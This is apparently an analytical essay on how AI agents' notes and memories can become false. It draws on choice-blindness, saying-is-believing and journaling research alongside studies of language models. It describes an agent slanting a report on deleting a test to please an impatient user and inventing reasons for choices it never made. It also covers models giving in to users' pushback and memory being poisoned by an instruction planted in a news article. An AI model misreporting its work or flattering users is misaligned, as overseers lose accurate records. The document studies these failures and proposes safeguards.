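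Most models therefore did much better than people, but their task was easier because each model still had its choice and its reasons in the context window, while the workers had to remember their choice. The card trick would be comparable only if the experimenter left the chosen photograph on the table with the participant's explanation written underneath.

In another version, Wu had the models give only the letter of the option they chose, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false attribution in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often. Six still rejected it nearly every time, and one rejected it more often than before.

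DeepSeek-R1 could still have caught the error, because its real choice, a single letter, remained in the conversation along with both responses. Wu concludes that some models compare the attribution with the wording of their earlier reasons, while others go back to the responses. But a model may also notice the mismatch and still go along with the user. In another condition, the user said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, and the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data. Written reasons could make a model less willing to defer, since it would have to contradict itself openly. A test that records only the reply cannot distinguish deference from a failure to notice the mismatch.

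Models also accepted the false attribution more readily when their initial preference was weak. The measure of preference strength was rough, because Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with a human annotator's preference for that pair. The fifteen models all date from 2025 or earlier, and all judged pairs from a single dataset.

### When a note keeps the conclusion and drops the reasons

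Notes tend to be short, and an index file limited to a few hundred lines often has room for "I chose the quick check" but not for the reasons. Wu's experiment suggests that leaving out the reasons makes some models easier to mislead. The risk could be greater with real notes, because a new session may not contain even the letter that contradicted the false attribution in the experiment.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests a similar situation in two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov told the models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten. Every run had exactly the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the models had not been hiding a choice.

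In a second version, the instructions stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. When asked what they had chosen, the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, although they had never chosen it. In a third version, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and added the result to the conversation. The model's later answer matched that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanation was also about that option.

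The models had no reason to object, because the options were arbitrary, nothing contradicted the stated choice, and they had to begin their explanations with "I chose index N because". Accepting the record was a sensible way to follow the instructions, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how gullible the models are. But it does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model made the recorded choice, let alone that it did so for the stated reason. A user who asks the coding agent why it preferred the quick check may learn only a plausible reason for that preference.

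When the instructions also gave a reason, that option 8 was even-numbered, the models repeated it. The researcher had written that reason and the models had chosen nothing, although Shkolnikov presents the result as the recovery of a reason that existed before the question. Keeping reasons in a file therefore helps only if they date from the moment of the choice.

An agent could easily undermine this safeguard by answering the user's question with an invented argument for the quick check and then saving that argument to its notes. The next session would find a conclusion with matching reasons, so comparing the two would make the false record look sound. Like Strandberg and colleagues' participants, the agent would have argued for a choice it never made, but its arguments would stay in the file word for word. A developer can reduce this risk by having the software date each explanation and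 keep later ones separate from the reasons the agent gave at the time.

### Whether a model disowns inserted words

People can sometimes reject a false record because they remember what they intended. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, tested whether a model has anything similar. Lindsey put an unrelated word into a Claude model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern of internal activity that represents the word to an earlier part of the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it.

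The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its internal activity before the word appeared. This is the closest thing in these studies to checking a record against an earlier intention. The ability is unreliable at best. Wu cites a success rate of only 20% for the best models in a related test, where they had to notice that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity.

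A note-reading agent cannot use even this limited ability on a choice it made last week, because the activity that preceded the choice ended with the old session. The same model may therefore be more likely to reject a false answer inserted into an ongoing conversation than a false note it reads later. A test that is relevant to notes has to present the false record in a later session than the one in which the model made the choice.

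### What an agent can check a note against

The most direct way to check a note is to compare it with another record of the same event. If the command log shows the full run, the note about the quick check is wrong. The other record must be independent of the note, so a long-term file compiled from the agent's daily notes can't be used for this check.

The agent can also recheck the original evidence, such as the two test plans, the code and the release date. From this it can work out which plan was better, but not which one it chose, since it may have chosen badly. It can still detect a false reason. If it reads in the note that the full run would have missed a deadline, but the project had no deadline, it has grounds to distrust the rest of the entry.

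Finally, the agent can use its present judgement and make the decision again without looking at the note. Gemma 3 12B did something like this when it dropped the substituted answers in the even-number task. The agent's software can open a new session with the same evidence as often as the developer likes.

How much a fresh decision reveals depends on how consistently the agent decides. Let *p* be the share of fresh runs in which it picks the full run, and let *s* be the probability, before checking, that the software recorded the opposite of the real choice. If the note records the quick check, then:

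$$P(\text{note is wrong}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-s)(1-p)}$$

Suppose the software reverses 5% of choices, an invented figure.

| Fresh runs that pick the full run | Probability that the note is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 84% |

If the agent almost always picks the full run when it decides again, a note recording the opposite choice is probably wrong, but if it is evenly divided between the plans, deciding again doesn't help show whether the note is accurate. The check is therefore weakest for close calls, where false records seem most likely to be accepted. Wu's models accepted more false records when their preferences were weak by the rough measure above, and Strandberg and colleagues' participants accepted more when they were less confident. The calculation also assumes that the fresh runs have all the information the agent had the first time. If the user had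 mentioned that the release could not wait, and nobody saved that remark, the agent might reject an accurate note.

The check the agent needs depends on how it will use the note. To decide which tests to run today, it can rely on the evidence and its present judgement, and its choice last week may not matter. To confirm a statement about its own past, such as "I chose the quick check", it needs an independent record. Its confidence in the statement is not enough, because that confidence may come from the note itself.

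A tester could collect real notes about choices, reverse the recorded choice in a random half of them, and give them to the agent in new sessions. Some notes would contain only the conclusion, some would also keep the original reasons, and some would point to a log that the agent can open. The tester should count objections separately from later choices, since neither Wu nor Shkolnikov measured whether a false record changes what a model does on a new task. The tester could also run the version with the log both with and without an instruction to check it, because an agent may not check the log unless told to.

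## Testing whether a description written for a reader replaces the original memory

Suppose the coding agent deletes a slow test that has not caught a bug in months. The deletion could be sensible or careless. The user hates waiting for tests, so the agent reports that it "streamlined the test suite". It would have described the deletion differently to a colleague who worries about bugs. Nothing in the report is false, unlike the switched records in choice blindness experiments. But if the agent saves the report as its note, it may conclude in a later session that the deletion was an improvement and delete more tests.

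People who slant a description to suit a listener tend to remember the subject later as they described it, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. But they still have some memory of what they originally learned, whereas an agent may have kept only the description.

### The experiment of 1978

Tory Higgins and Steven Rholes first demonstrated the effect in 1978. Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, describe their procedure, which later researchers have mostly kept:

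1. A participant hears that they will describe a man called Donald to someone who knows him, and that this person likes him (or dislikes him).
2. The participant reads an essay about Donald. Each passage fits a good trait and a bad one equally well. If he rarely changes his mind, for example, he may be persistent or stubborn.
3. The participant writes a description of Donald without naming him, so that the reader can pick him out from several people.
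4. Later, the participant recalls the original essay as accurately as possible.

Participants described Donald more favourably to a reader who liked him. They then remembered the essay about him as more favourable too, even when the researchers did not test their memory until two weeks later. The effect disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the reader's attitude was not enough to change what they remembered.

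In these experiments, participants knew the reader's attitude before they read the essay, so it could have affected how they read it. An agent may do its work before it learns who will read the report. Kopietz and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 37 people learned the reader's attitude only after reading. Their descriptions (*d* = 1.47) and memories (*d* = 1.24) were still biased, and a statistical analysis suggested that the bias in memory came from the description.

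### Shared reality

Higgins later explained the effect through *shared reality*, the sense that another person shares one's view of something. When the evidence is ambiguous, people feel they can rely on a view more if someone whose judgement they trust agrees with it. On this account, writers come to believe their slanted description because they think the reader shares it, not merely because they wrote it.

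Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested whether a description written for a reader replaces the original memory. In three experiments, students in Cologne described a man called Michael to a reader called Armin, who supposedly had to identify Michael among 30 people.

In the first experiment, the researchers told each of 65 students, ten minutes after the student had written the description, either that Armin had identified Michael or that he had failed to. In the second, with 66 students, nobody received feedback, and Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee at a hairdressing school. The third, with 127 students, varied both the feedback and who Armin was. Two raters who did not know the conditions scored each recollection from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

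| Experiment | Reader | Feedback | Recall if reader liked Michael | Recall if reader disliked him | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fellow student | Identified him | +0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | Fellow student | Failed | +0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Fellow student | None | +0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Hairdressing trainee | None | +0.75 | +0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Fellow student | Identified him | +1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
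| 3 | Fellow student | Failed | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Hairdressing trainee | Identified him | +0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Hairdressing trainee | Failed | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The students slanted their descriptions in every condition. In the first experiment, the descriptions averaged +1.00 for a reader who liked Michael and −0.86 for one who disliked him. Because the feedback came after the students had written their descriptions, it must have changed how much they relied on them, not how they wrote them.

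The evidence about feedback is stronger than the evidence about the reader's group. In the third experiment, the reader's group had no reliable effect overall. Students who heard that the hairdressing trainee had identified Michael showed a gap of 0.85, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that hearing of this success made up for the students' doubts about an outsider. They had planned their samples to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a small bias in the conditions where they found none.

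Students who rated Armin's judgement of people as more trustworthy generally showed more bias. In the third experiment, trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of feedback. These findings are correlational, but they fit the shared-reality account.

Dissonance and self-perception theories explain the pattern less well. A failed description is an unwelcome result of one's own free choice, so dissonance theory would predict more change after failure, not less. Self-perception theory can't explain the pattern through discounting, because feedback that arrives ten minutes later cannot have caused the description.

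The reason for slanting a description also seems to matter. Kopietz and colleagues found the memory bias when people adapted to the reader's attitude of their own accord, but not when they were ordered to match it. In a second experiment, they gave people false feedback about their ability to judge others. Only people given reason to doubt their judgement slanted their descriptions. These people then became more confident in their view of the person they had described, and remembered the person in line with their slanted descriptions.

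The evidence on orders is mixed. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Alexander Todorov in which a prominent instruction to match the reader removed the bias from people's impressions of the person but not from their memories. A developer therefore can't assume that a slanted report is harmless just because someone ordered the slant.

### Typing to a reader and talking to one

In almost all of this research, people wrote descriptions for a reader who did not exist. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, compared typing with talking. Seventy students in Tianjin each described one person online and another face to face. The listener was working with the experimenters and supposedly liked or disliked the people described.

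The effect appeared in both settings. Yin and Liu then measured how far each recollection lay from neutral, in either direction:

| | Online | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Listener liked the person | 1.76 | 3.17 |
| Listener disliked the person | 2.10 | 0.78 |

They conclude that online communication strengthens the bias when the listener is negative and weakens it when the listener is positive. They attribute this to anonymity, which makes people less restrained.

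Talking in person may simply have made everyone's memories more positive, by around 1.4 points, without changing how strongly the listener's attitude affected them. If nearly all recollections leaned towards the listener's attitude, the two groups differed by about 3.9 points online and about 4.0 points face to face.

Politeness could produce such a shift. In the face-to-face setting, the listener reacted with gestures and expressions, and the students expected to rate each other and discuss the conversation afterwards, whereas online they expected no further contact. Questionnaires on shared reality did not explain the difference between the settings. For an agent, which usually types everything, the main lesson is that a writer's expectations about what happens next can affect the text, just as the reader's opinion can.

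### What the stages become in an agent

For an agent, the session takes the place of the essay about Donald. It contains the commands the agent ran, their output and the user's messages. The agent can learn the reader's attitude from the conversation, the standing instructions or an older note. The description is whatever the agent writes about the session, and the recall test comes when a later session has to work from that description.

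How the agent slants the description probably depends on who will read it. Users often make their attitude plain, and most of the models in Wu's experiment gave way when a user said the other answer was better, so the agent is likely to slant the description somewhat towards the user. A supervisor, whether a person or a program that reviews the work, may be judging the agent, so the agent has a reason to make its conduct look careful. None of the studies here tested that.

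The agent's later self is an unusual reader because it has no attitude towards the session until it reads the note. The agent fits the note to the instruction for writing notes instead of to a reader's attitude. If the instruction is to record lasting facts, the agent has a reason to describe a passing event as permanent.

While the session is open, the agent is better placed than a student in Cologne to check its report against the original, because the original is in its context window word for word. After the session closes, the agent may be much worse placed than the student.

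In the first Cologne experiment, the descriptions for the two kinds of reader were 1.86 points apart. After successful identification, the students' recollections were 1.47 points apart, which suggests that about four-fifths of the slant carried over into their recollections. After failed identification, less than a tenth did. Students who stopped trusting their description could still use their memory of the essay.

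If an agent kept only its report and later learns that the user rejected the report, it can trust the report less, but it can't recover the fact that it never checked what the deleted test covered. It could guess that a report written for an impatient user left out some risks, but it wouldn't know which ones.

The agent's environment may preserve part of what was in the original memory. Software projects usually keep old versions of their files, so the deleted test is probably still available to inspect, but the agent's doubts about deleting it are lost unless it wrote them down.

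### From a passing remark to a stored trait

An experiment on current models shows how much can change when an agent writes a note. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models help a user with an everyday job, such as organising a garage or setting up a television. Along the way, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Cahyono then asked each model to save notes about the user. In a new session with those notes in memory, the user asked an unrelated question, such as where to put a generator during a storm.

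Three of the models mentioned the anxiety or the trouble with numbers and forms in all their notes, GPT-6 Luna in 99% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78%. Without the remark, such notes appeared in at most 5% of cases. After a user complained once while tidying a garage, Luna wrote in one note that the user "gets anxious easily".

Cahyono measured the later effect by counting answers that left out at least one critical point, such as the danger of carbon monoxide from a generator. Two other models judged the answers to 100 questions.

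| Model | Critical point missing, no earlier chat | Missing after the chat with the remark | Increase over the same chat without the remark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 14% | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 16% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 9% | 4 |

The last column shows the effect of the remark alone. Any earlier chat, with the notes it produced, could make later answers less complete. This happened with Gemini, where the rate rose to 27% even when the user had said nothing about anxiety. The remark had a clear further effect only in DeepSeek, and Haiku's result was borderline. Each model answered each question only once after the chat without the remark, so the experiment could have missed small effects in the other models.

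A note can therefore contain an exaggerated claim that hardly changes what the model does. DeepSeek may be different because it acts on such claims deliberately. In a related condition, where the memory simply listed the same traits, 78% of its reasoning traces included a decision to leave something out for the user's sake. This looks like an attempt to be considerate, based on a questionable description of the user, and it could occur without a distorted memory.

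The effect was much larger when the stored text described what the user wanted. In another version, the models summarised a news article containing an instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user preferred very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. Gemini later left out a critical point in 93% of answers and DeepSeek in 84%, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the instruction. Haiku never saved the preference, and its answers did not change.

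The experiment tests only part of saying-is-believing. The models wrote about a user rather than themselves, and they had no reader whose attitude they could match. The prompt also asked for "lasting facts about the user", which may lead a model to record a single remark as a trait. A developer could instead ask for what the user said and when, but Cahyono did not test other note-writing prompts. Models wrote and checked the questions, and one non-expert reviewed them. A test with a simulated reader did not show that the omissions generally led to worse decisions.

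### How notes lose their hedges

A writer can also overstate their certainty in a description. An agent may write "I think the deleted test was redundant, but I didn't check" and a week later find only "the deleted test was redundant" in its notes.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from conversations. mem0 stored that Alice's clearance was "admin" after a casual remark that a user had mentioned her promotion. Both products turned every such remark in the test into a flat fact, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. Changing the language model behind mem0 made little difference, since each of the four models Kwon tried removed the hedge from at least four of five phrasings.

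A third product, Zep, preserved only some kinds of doubt. In a test with twelve invented people, it never turned "probably an admin" into a fact, but it turned claims that began with "rumor has it" into facts for eleven of the twelve.

Kwon tested whether the lost wording matters by putting different versions of the claim directly into the memory of agents that decided who could open restricted files. The claim was false in every case. The table shows how often the agents approved a request they should have refused or passed to a person.

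| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| She is "reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| She is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
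| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests, because the models approved every request that the false clearance would cover. Most hedges made a difference, but naming an official source or adding "reportedly" did not. The models' stated reasons suggest that they failed on "reportedly" in different ways. GPT-4o mini and Llama ignored the word, while Sonnet usually noted that nobody had verified the claim but still approved the request.

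These are mostly older models. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version approved nothing based on "probably", and GPT-5.4 also treated most hearsay as doubtful. But even a better model can't respond to a hedge if the memory product has already removed it.

When the store saved messages verbatim, only Sonnet stopped approving requests. The other four models approved as many as they did with the rewritten fact. The saved sentence, "a user noted Alice was promoted", hardly sounds doubtful, so a clearer hedge might have helped.

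Other remedies worked better. When Kwon told the model that extracts the facts to keep the speaker's degree of certainty, wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and confident statements were still recorded as confident. Adding a second source helped more. Three models that could also check a staff directory made no wrong approvals and passed no requests to a person unnecessarily, although the directory was always correct, which real ones are not. Without a second source, agents told to distrust the memory passed every request to a person, even when the memory was right.

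A note can also become wrong even if the original statement had no hedge to lose. In some tests, Alice really had been an admin but later lost that status outside the conversations the products had access to. Both products kept the old fact without marking it as out of date. When she lost the status within those conversations, they corrected the note.

Kwon worked alone and built all the scenarios, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The claims were also about somebody else's clearance, and an agent might treat a doubt about its own conduct differently, both when writing the note and when reading it.

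### Testing an agent with and without the original

A tester could follow the procedure of 1978 quite closely. The material would be logs of real sessions in which the agent's conduct is open to two readings, like the deleted test. The agent would write a report on each log for a reader who prizes speed or for one who prizes caution. New sessions would then receive one of the following:

- the report alone
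- the log alone
- the report and the log
- the log and the reader's preference, with no report

The tester would ask some of these sessions to reconstruct what happened and give others new tasks to see whether they delete tests. The last version corresponds to the participants who knew the reader's attitude but wrote nothing. In the other three, the new session should not include the reader's preference, because otherwise the agent might delete tests just to please that reader.

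If the two reports lead to different conduct only when the log is absent, the agent was missing information, and restoring the log solves the problem. If conduct still differs when the log is present, the report is competing with the original, as it does in people. The tester could then check whether this happens under the same conditions as in people, by telling some sessions that the reader accepted the report and others that the reader couldn't understand it. If the shared-reality account is right, the report should lose most of its influence in the second case. Presenting the same report as another agent's work would show whether any of its influence comes from the agent believing it wrote the report.

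A developer can keep the original log without waiting for the test result. The software can store the log and put a link to it in the note. It can also have the agent write its notes from the log instead of from the report to the user, in a separate step that doesn't mention what the user likes to hear. Doubts should appear in the sentence they qualify, since Kwon found that a separate "unverified" label was an unreliable warning. The agent should keep the link whenever it condenses its notes, because each rewrite can remove another hedge.

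## Testing whether regular self-reflective writing changes the writer

Suppose a developer has the coding agent end every session with a paragraph about how the work went and what mattered in it. After six months the file holds more than a hundred paragraphs, and the software loads some of them into each new session. Many people keep journals hoping the habit will change them. If journaling does change people, the agent's values might also shift gradually, even if no entry contained an error or a slant.

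The word "journaling" covers at least three practices. In *expressive writing*, people write about an upsetting event in a few short sessions. In *values writing*, which psychologists call self-affirmation, they pick a value that matters to them and explain why it does. An ordinary diary, which the agent's file most resembles, has no set topic and can go on for years. Diaries are the hardest of the three to study. Researchers can assign people at random to the first two, but diarists have usually chosen to keep a diary, so they may have differed from other people before they started.

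### Expressive writing

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, Pennebaker and Beall (1986) had 46 students write for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. One group described trivial things, such as their shoes or their living room. The others wrote about upsetting experiences of their own, and could keep to one or choose a new one each evening. Some described only their feelings, some only the facts, and some both. The university health centre then reported how often each student had come in because of illness.

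| Topic | Visits before (11 weeks) | Visits after (6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial things | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Feelings about the event | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts of the event | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Health centre visits by the students who wrote about both stayed level over a period more than twice as long as the one before the writing, while the other groups' visits rose. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055), and each group had only 11 or 12 members. Writing about feelings also put students in a worse mood immediately afterwards. Pennebaker and Beall called their results "promising rather than definitive", and noted that some students had since begun writing about their experiences on their own.

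Later researchers mostly used three to five sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, combined 146 randomised studies and found an average correlation of .075 between expressive writing and better outcomes, a small effect (*d* ≈ 0.15). Two earlier meta-analyses, of 13 and 9 studies, had found correlations of .230 and .101. Newer reviews disagree on whether expressive writing has any psychological benefit. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* lists reviews from 2015 and 2019 that found a benefit and a 2018 review that did not.

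Researchers also disagree about why expressive writing would help. Pennebaker first thought it relieved the strain of holding something back. But in a 1996 experiment that Frattaroli describes, people who wrote about an invented trauma as if it were their own also made fewer visits to the doctor. Pennebaker later found that the people who benefited most used words such as "because" and "know" more often as they went on, which suggests they were making sense of what had happened. Other theories are that writers gain confidence in handling their emotions or talk more to their friends afterwards.

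### Values writing in schools

In *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap*, Cohen, Garcia and colleagues (2006) tested writing about personal values in two field experiments with seventh-graders at a racially mixed school in the north-eastern United States. In an exercise of about 15 minutes, pupils marked the values that were important to them and wrote briefly about why. A comparison group wrote about values that were unimportant to them. The exercise was meant to protect Black pupils from the stress of being judged by a stereotype by reminding them of what they cared about. Black pupils who did it got better grades in the course where they did the exercise than Black pupils in the comparison group, and the difference was about 40% of the gap between Black and white pupils.

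In a follow-up, *Recursive Processes in Self-Affirmation*, Cohen, Garcia and colleagues studied three groups of pupils, 416 in all, who did a series of such exercises. They reported that the exercises raised Black pupils' average grades by 0.24 grade points over two years.

Larger trials have given mixed results. Borman, Grigg and Hanselman, in *An Effort to Close Achievement Gaps at Scale Through Self-Affirmation*, randomised seventh-graders in 11 schools and found smaller benefits than the earlier studies had. IES, the research arm of the US education department, reports that the work in those schools in Madison, Wisconsin, involved 2,328 pupils over two school years. All three researchers then joined another large replication, *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects and Theorized Sources of Heterogeneity* (Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues, 2016), which found no benefit, with estimates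 precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.10. A trial with about 2,500 pupils near Philadelphia also failed to reproduce the large gains. FORRT's *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 2006 study and classes them all as failures.

By contrast, *The impacts of a brief middle-school self-affirmation intervention* (2021) reports that the exercise raised on-time graduation among students of colour by 10 percentage points, years after they wrote the essays. If the result is right, the school probably amplified a small early effect, with slightly better grades leading to more encouragement or harder courses. A few short essays seem unlikely to have raised graduation this much by themselves.

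Most studies of both procedures measured health, mood or grades, so they bear only indirectly on whether reflective writing changes values. Values writing isn't designed to change them, because pupils pick a value they already hold. A researcher could ask whether pupils hold that value more firmly or act on it more often afterwards, but couldn't tell from better grades.

### Writing without rereading

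Pennebaker and Beall asked students to leave each essay in a box by the door, and collected all but 10 of the 184 essays, so almost none of the students could have reread their work. The values exercise also asked pupils to choose and write, but did not ask them to return to an earlier essay. Any benefit must therefore have come from writing and from what people remembered and did afterwards. Four months later, the students in Pennebaker and Beall's study who had written about their feelings said they had thought about their essays more than the others had.

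Writing can also help an agent during a session, because what it writes may improve its next step. But if its weights are fixed, the benefit carries into the next session only if the agent rereads what it wrote or has changed the project because of it. The main experiments on people left out rereading, so they tested the effect of writing alone, which an agent loses when the session ends.

The few studies of people rereading their own entries tested memory or predictions, not whether rereading changes what someone values. In 1986 Craig Barclay and Henry Wellman had students record everyday events and later try to recognise their own entries among altered ones. The students often accepted altered entries as their own. Ting Zhang and colleagues found in 2014 that people underestimate how interesting they will later find their own records of ordinary experiences. Human research on journals therefore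 gives a developer little basis for predicting how rereading a journal would affect an agent.

Accuracy also matters more for the agent. A person who writes about an invented trauma knows that it is invented, but an agent may later read an invented account as fact.

### Imitation of past records

Studies of agents that reread their own records are mostly about how well the agents do their jobs. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this *experience-following*.

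Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so some of this resemblance would appear even without memory. Changing what the agent stores gives better evidence that the records matter. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Xiong and colleagues compared four ways of managing memory in three agents, which ran mostly on GPT-4o mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

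| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents performed worse when they kept every record than when they stored nothing new. They copied their earlier mistakes, and the software then saved the copies as further examples. The network agent's performance hardly changed under any of the first three policies, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

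Self-perception is not needed to explain this. The coding agent might read an entry about a small script that it shipped untested and treat the next small script the same way, without concluding anything about its own character. This could happen even if it had not written the entry. GPT-4o, a different model, generated the network agent's starting examples, and the driving agent's were human-quality reference paths. Xiong and colleagues did not compare identical records under different authors' names, so their results show a context effect but not whether authorship matters.

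### Decline through repeated rewriting

A file that grows by a paragraph per session soon becomes too long to load, so developers often have the agent condense it, as OpenClaw does. Each time, the model rewrites text that earlier rewrites have already changed.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any notes. The model then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions in view, and updated a file of lessons after each one. After ten rounds it could solve only 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle. (The abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed 54% of the puzzles, but the main text and the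 chart show that it still solved about that share and failed about 46%.)

Some of this drop could be chance, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another attempt. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without notes. Its average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten. The fairest comparison is between the first and tenth rounds, because neither result affected which puzzles were chosen. It suggests that nine more rounds of rewriting lowered the success rate by about 17 percentage points.

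The researchers also let a coding agent manage its own notes freely, using four models from 2026:

| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined. The decline looks somewhat larger than it was, because the highest of many measurements is usually raised by chance. Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes, so rewriting notes does not always cancel the benefit of keeping them.

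How the model updated its notes made a large difference. After 400 steps, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of puzzles if it could edit old lessons and 50.0% if it could only add new ones. If it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing, it solved 70.0%. With the raw records and no lessons, it solved 76.6%.

Rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as memory products remove hedges from facts. On a page summarising the work, Zhang gives an example from GPT-5-mini. The model's first note on a puzzle about recolouring the largest object mentioned "max size". Fifty rounds later, the note mentioned only the maximum of an unspecified "numeric attribute". Zhang suggests that each rewrite moves the text away from what happened and towards the model's general pattern for a good lesson.

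Something similar could happen to an identity file. "I skip slow tests on small scripts when the user is in a hurry" might become "I skip slow tests", and later "I value efficiency". The first sentence describes a narrow habit, while the last is so vague that it could justify almost anything or have no effect. It is an open question which of these would happen to an agent's choices, because the puzzle experiments tested lessons about problems, not descriptions of the solver.

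The good results with raw records seem to conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose agents got worse when they kept everything. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues mostly gave their models records of successful work or correct solutions, whereas Xiong and colleagues' agents also stored their own failures. Raw records avoid the damage done by rewriting, but the agent can still copy the mistakes in them.

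### Wrong diagnoses that persist

An agent's reflections can also be wrong from the start. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion, an agent that writes a critique of itself after each failure and reads it before trying again. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and did household tasks in a text-based game. In 16 of the 50 tasks where it wrote at least one critique, at least half of the later critiques nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 critiques from those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one case, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 critiques were about a tomato and a microwave. The game restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

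The wrong critiques clearly did harm in only two of the 16 tasks. When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved those two on its first try instead of needing seven or eight. It still didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The harm on those 14 is hard to judge because Dixit and colleagues report the agent's original results inconsistently. They give an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these tasks, but also say that the agent solved none within ten.

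A newer model, GPT-4o mini, avoided this mistake and named the right object in all 142 of its critiques, but it did little better, solving only two of the 16 tasks. Accurate notes about a failure are not enough if the model lacks the skill to do the task.

Even so, later models often misdiagnose their failures. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether an agent's run had gone wrong, where, and why. They were wrong about whether the run had failed in only 6% of cases, but each answered all three questions correctly less than 30% of the time. Their most common error was giving the wrong cause. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

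*Honest Lying* also tested a remedy. Before the agent wrote its critique, a simple program gave it its failed actions and the game's response to each. The agent then named the right object in 86% of its critiques and solved three of the 16 tasks. Du describes a related safeguard, requiring the agent to cite specific episodes for every general claim. To write that a service is unreliable, for example, it might have to point to three separate failures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends separating the model that writes a lesson from whatever decides whether to keep it, because an agent that judges its own work can store errors that look consistent.

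A wrong claim about values could be harder to correct than a wrong claim about a mug. In the game, the agent keeps seeing which object it needs, but if it wrongly writes that it prefers speed, it will find nothing in an ordinary coding task to correct that. If it acts on the claim, its behavior will seem to confirm it.

### From task performance to values

These agent studies measured whether the agents did their tasks correctly or diagnosed failures accurately. To find out whether the results also apply to values, a tester would have to count an agent's choices between acceptable options, on tasks unlike those in its records. An agent that skips tests only when a new script resembles one in its records may just be copying the old entry.

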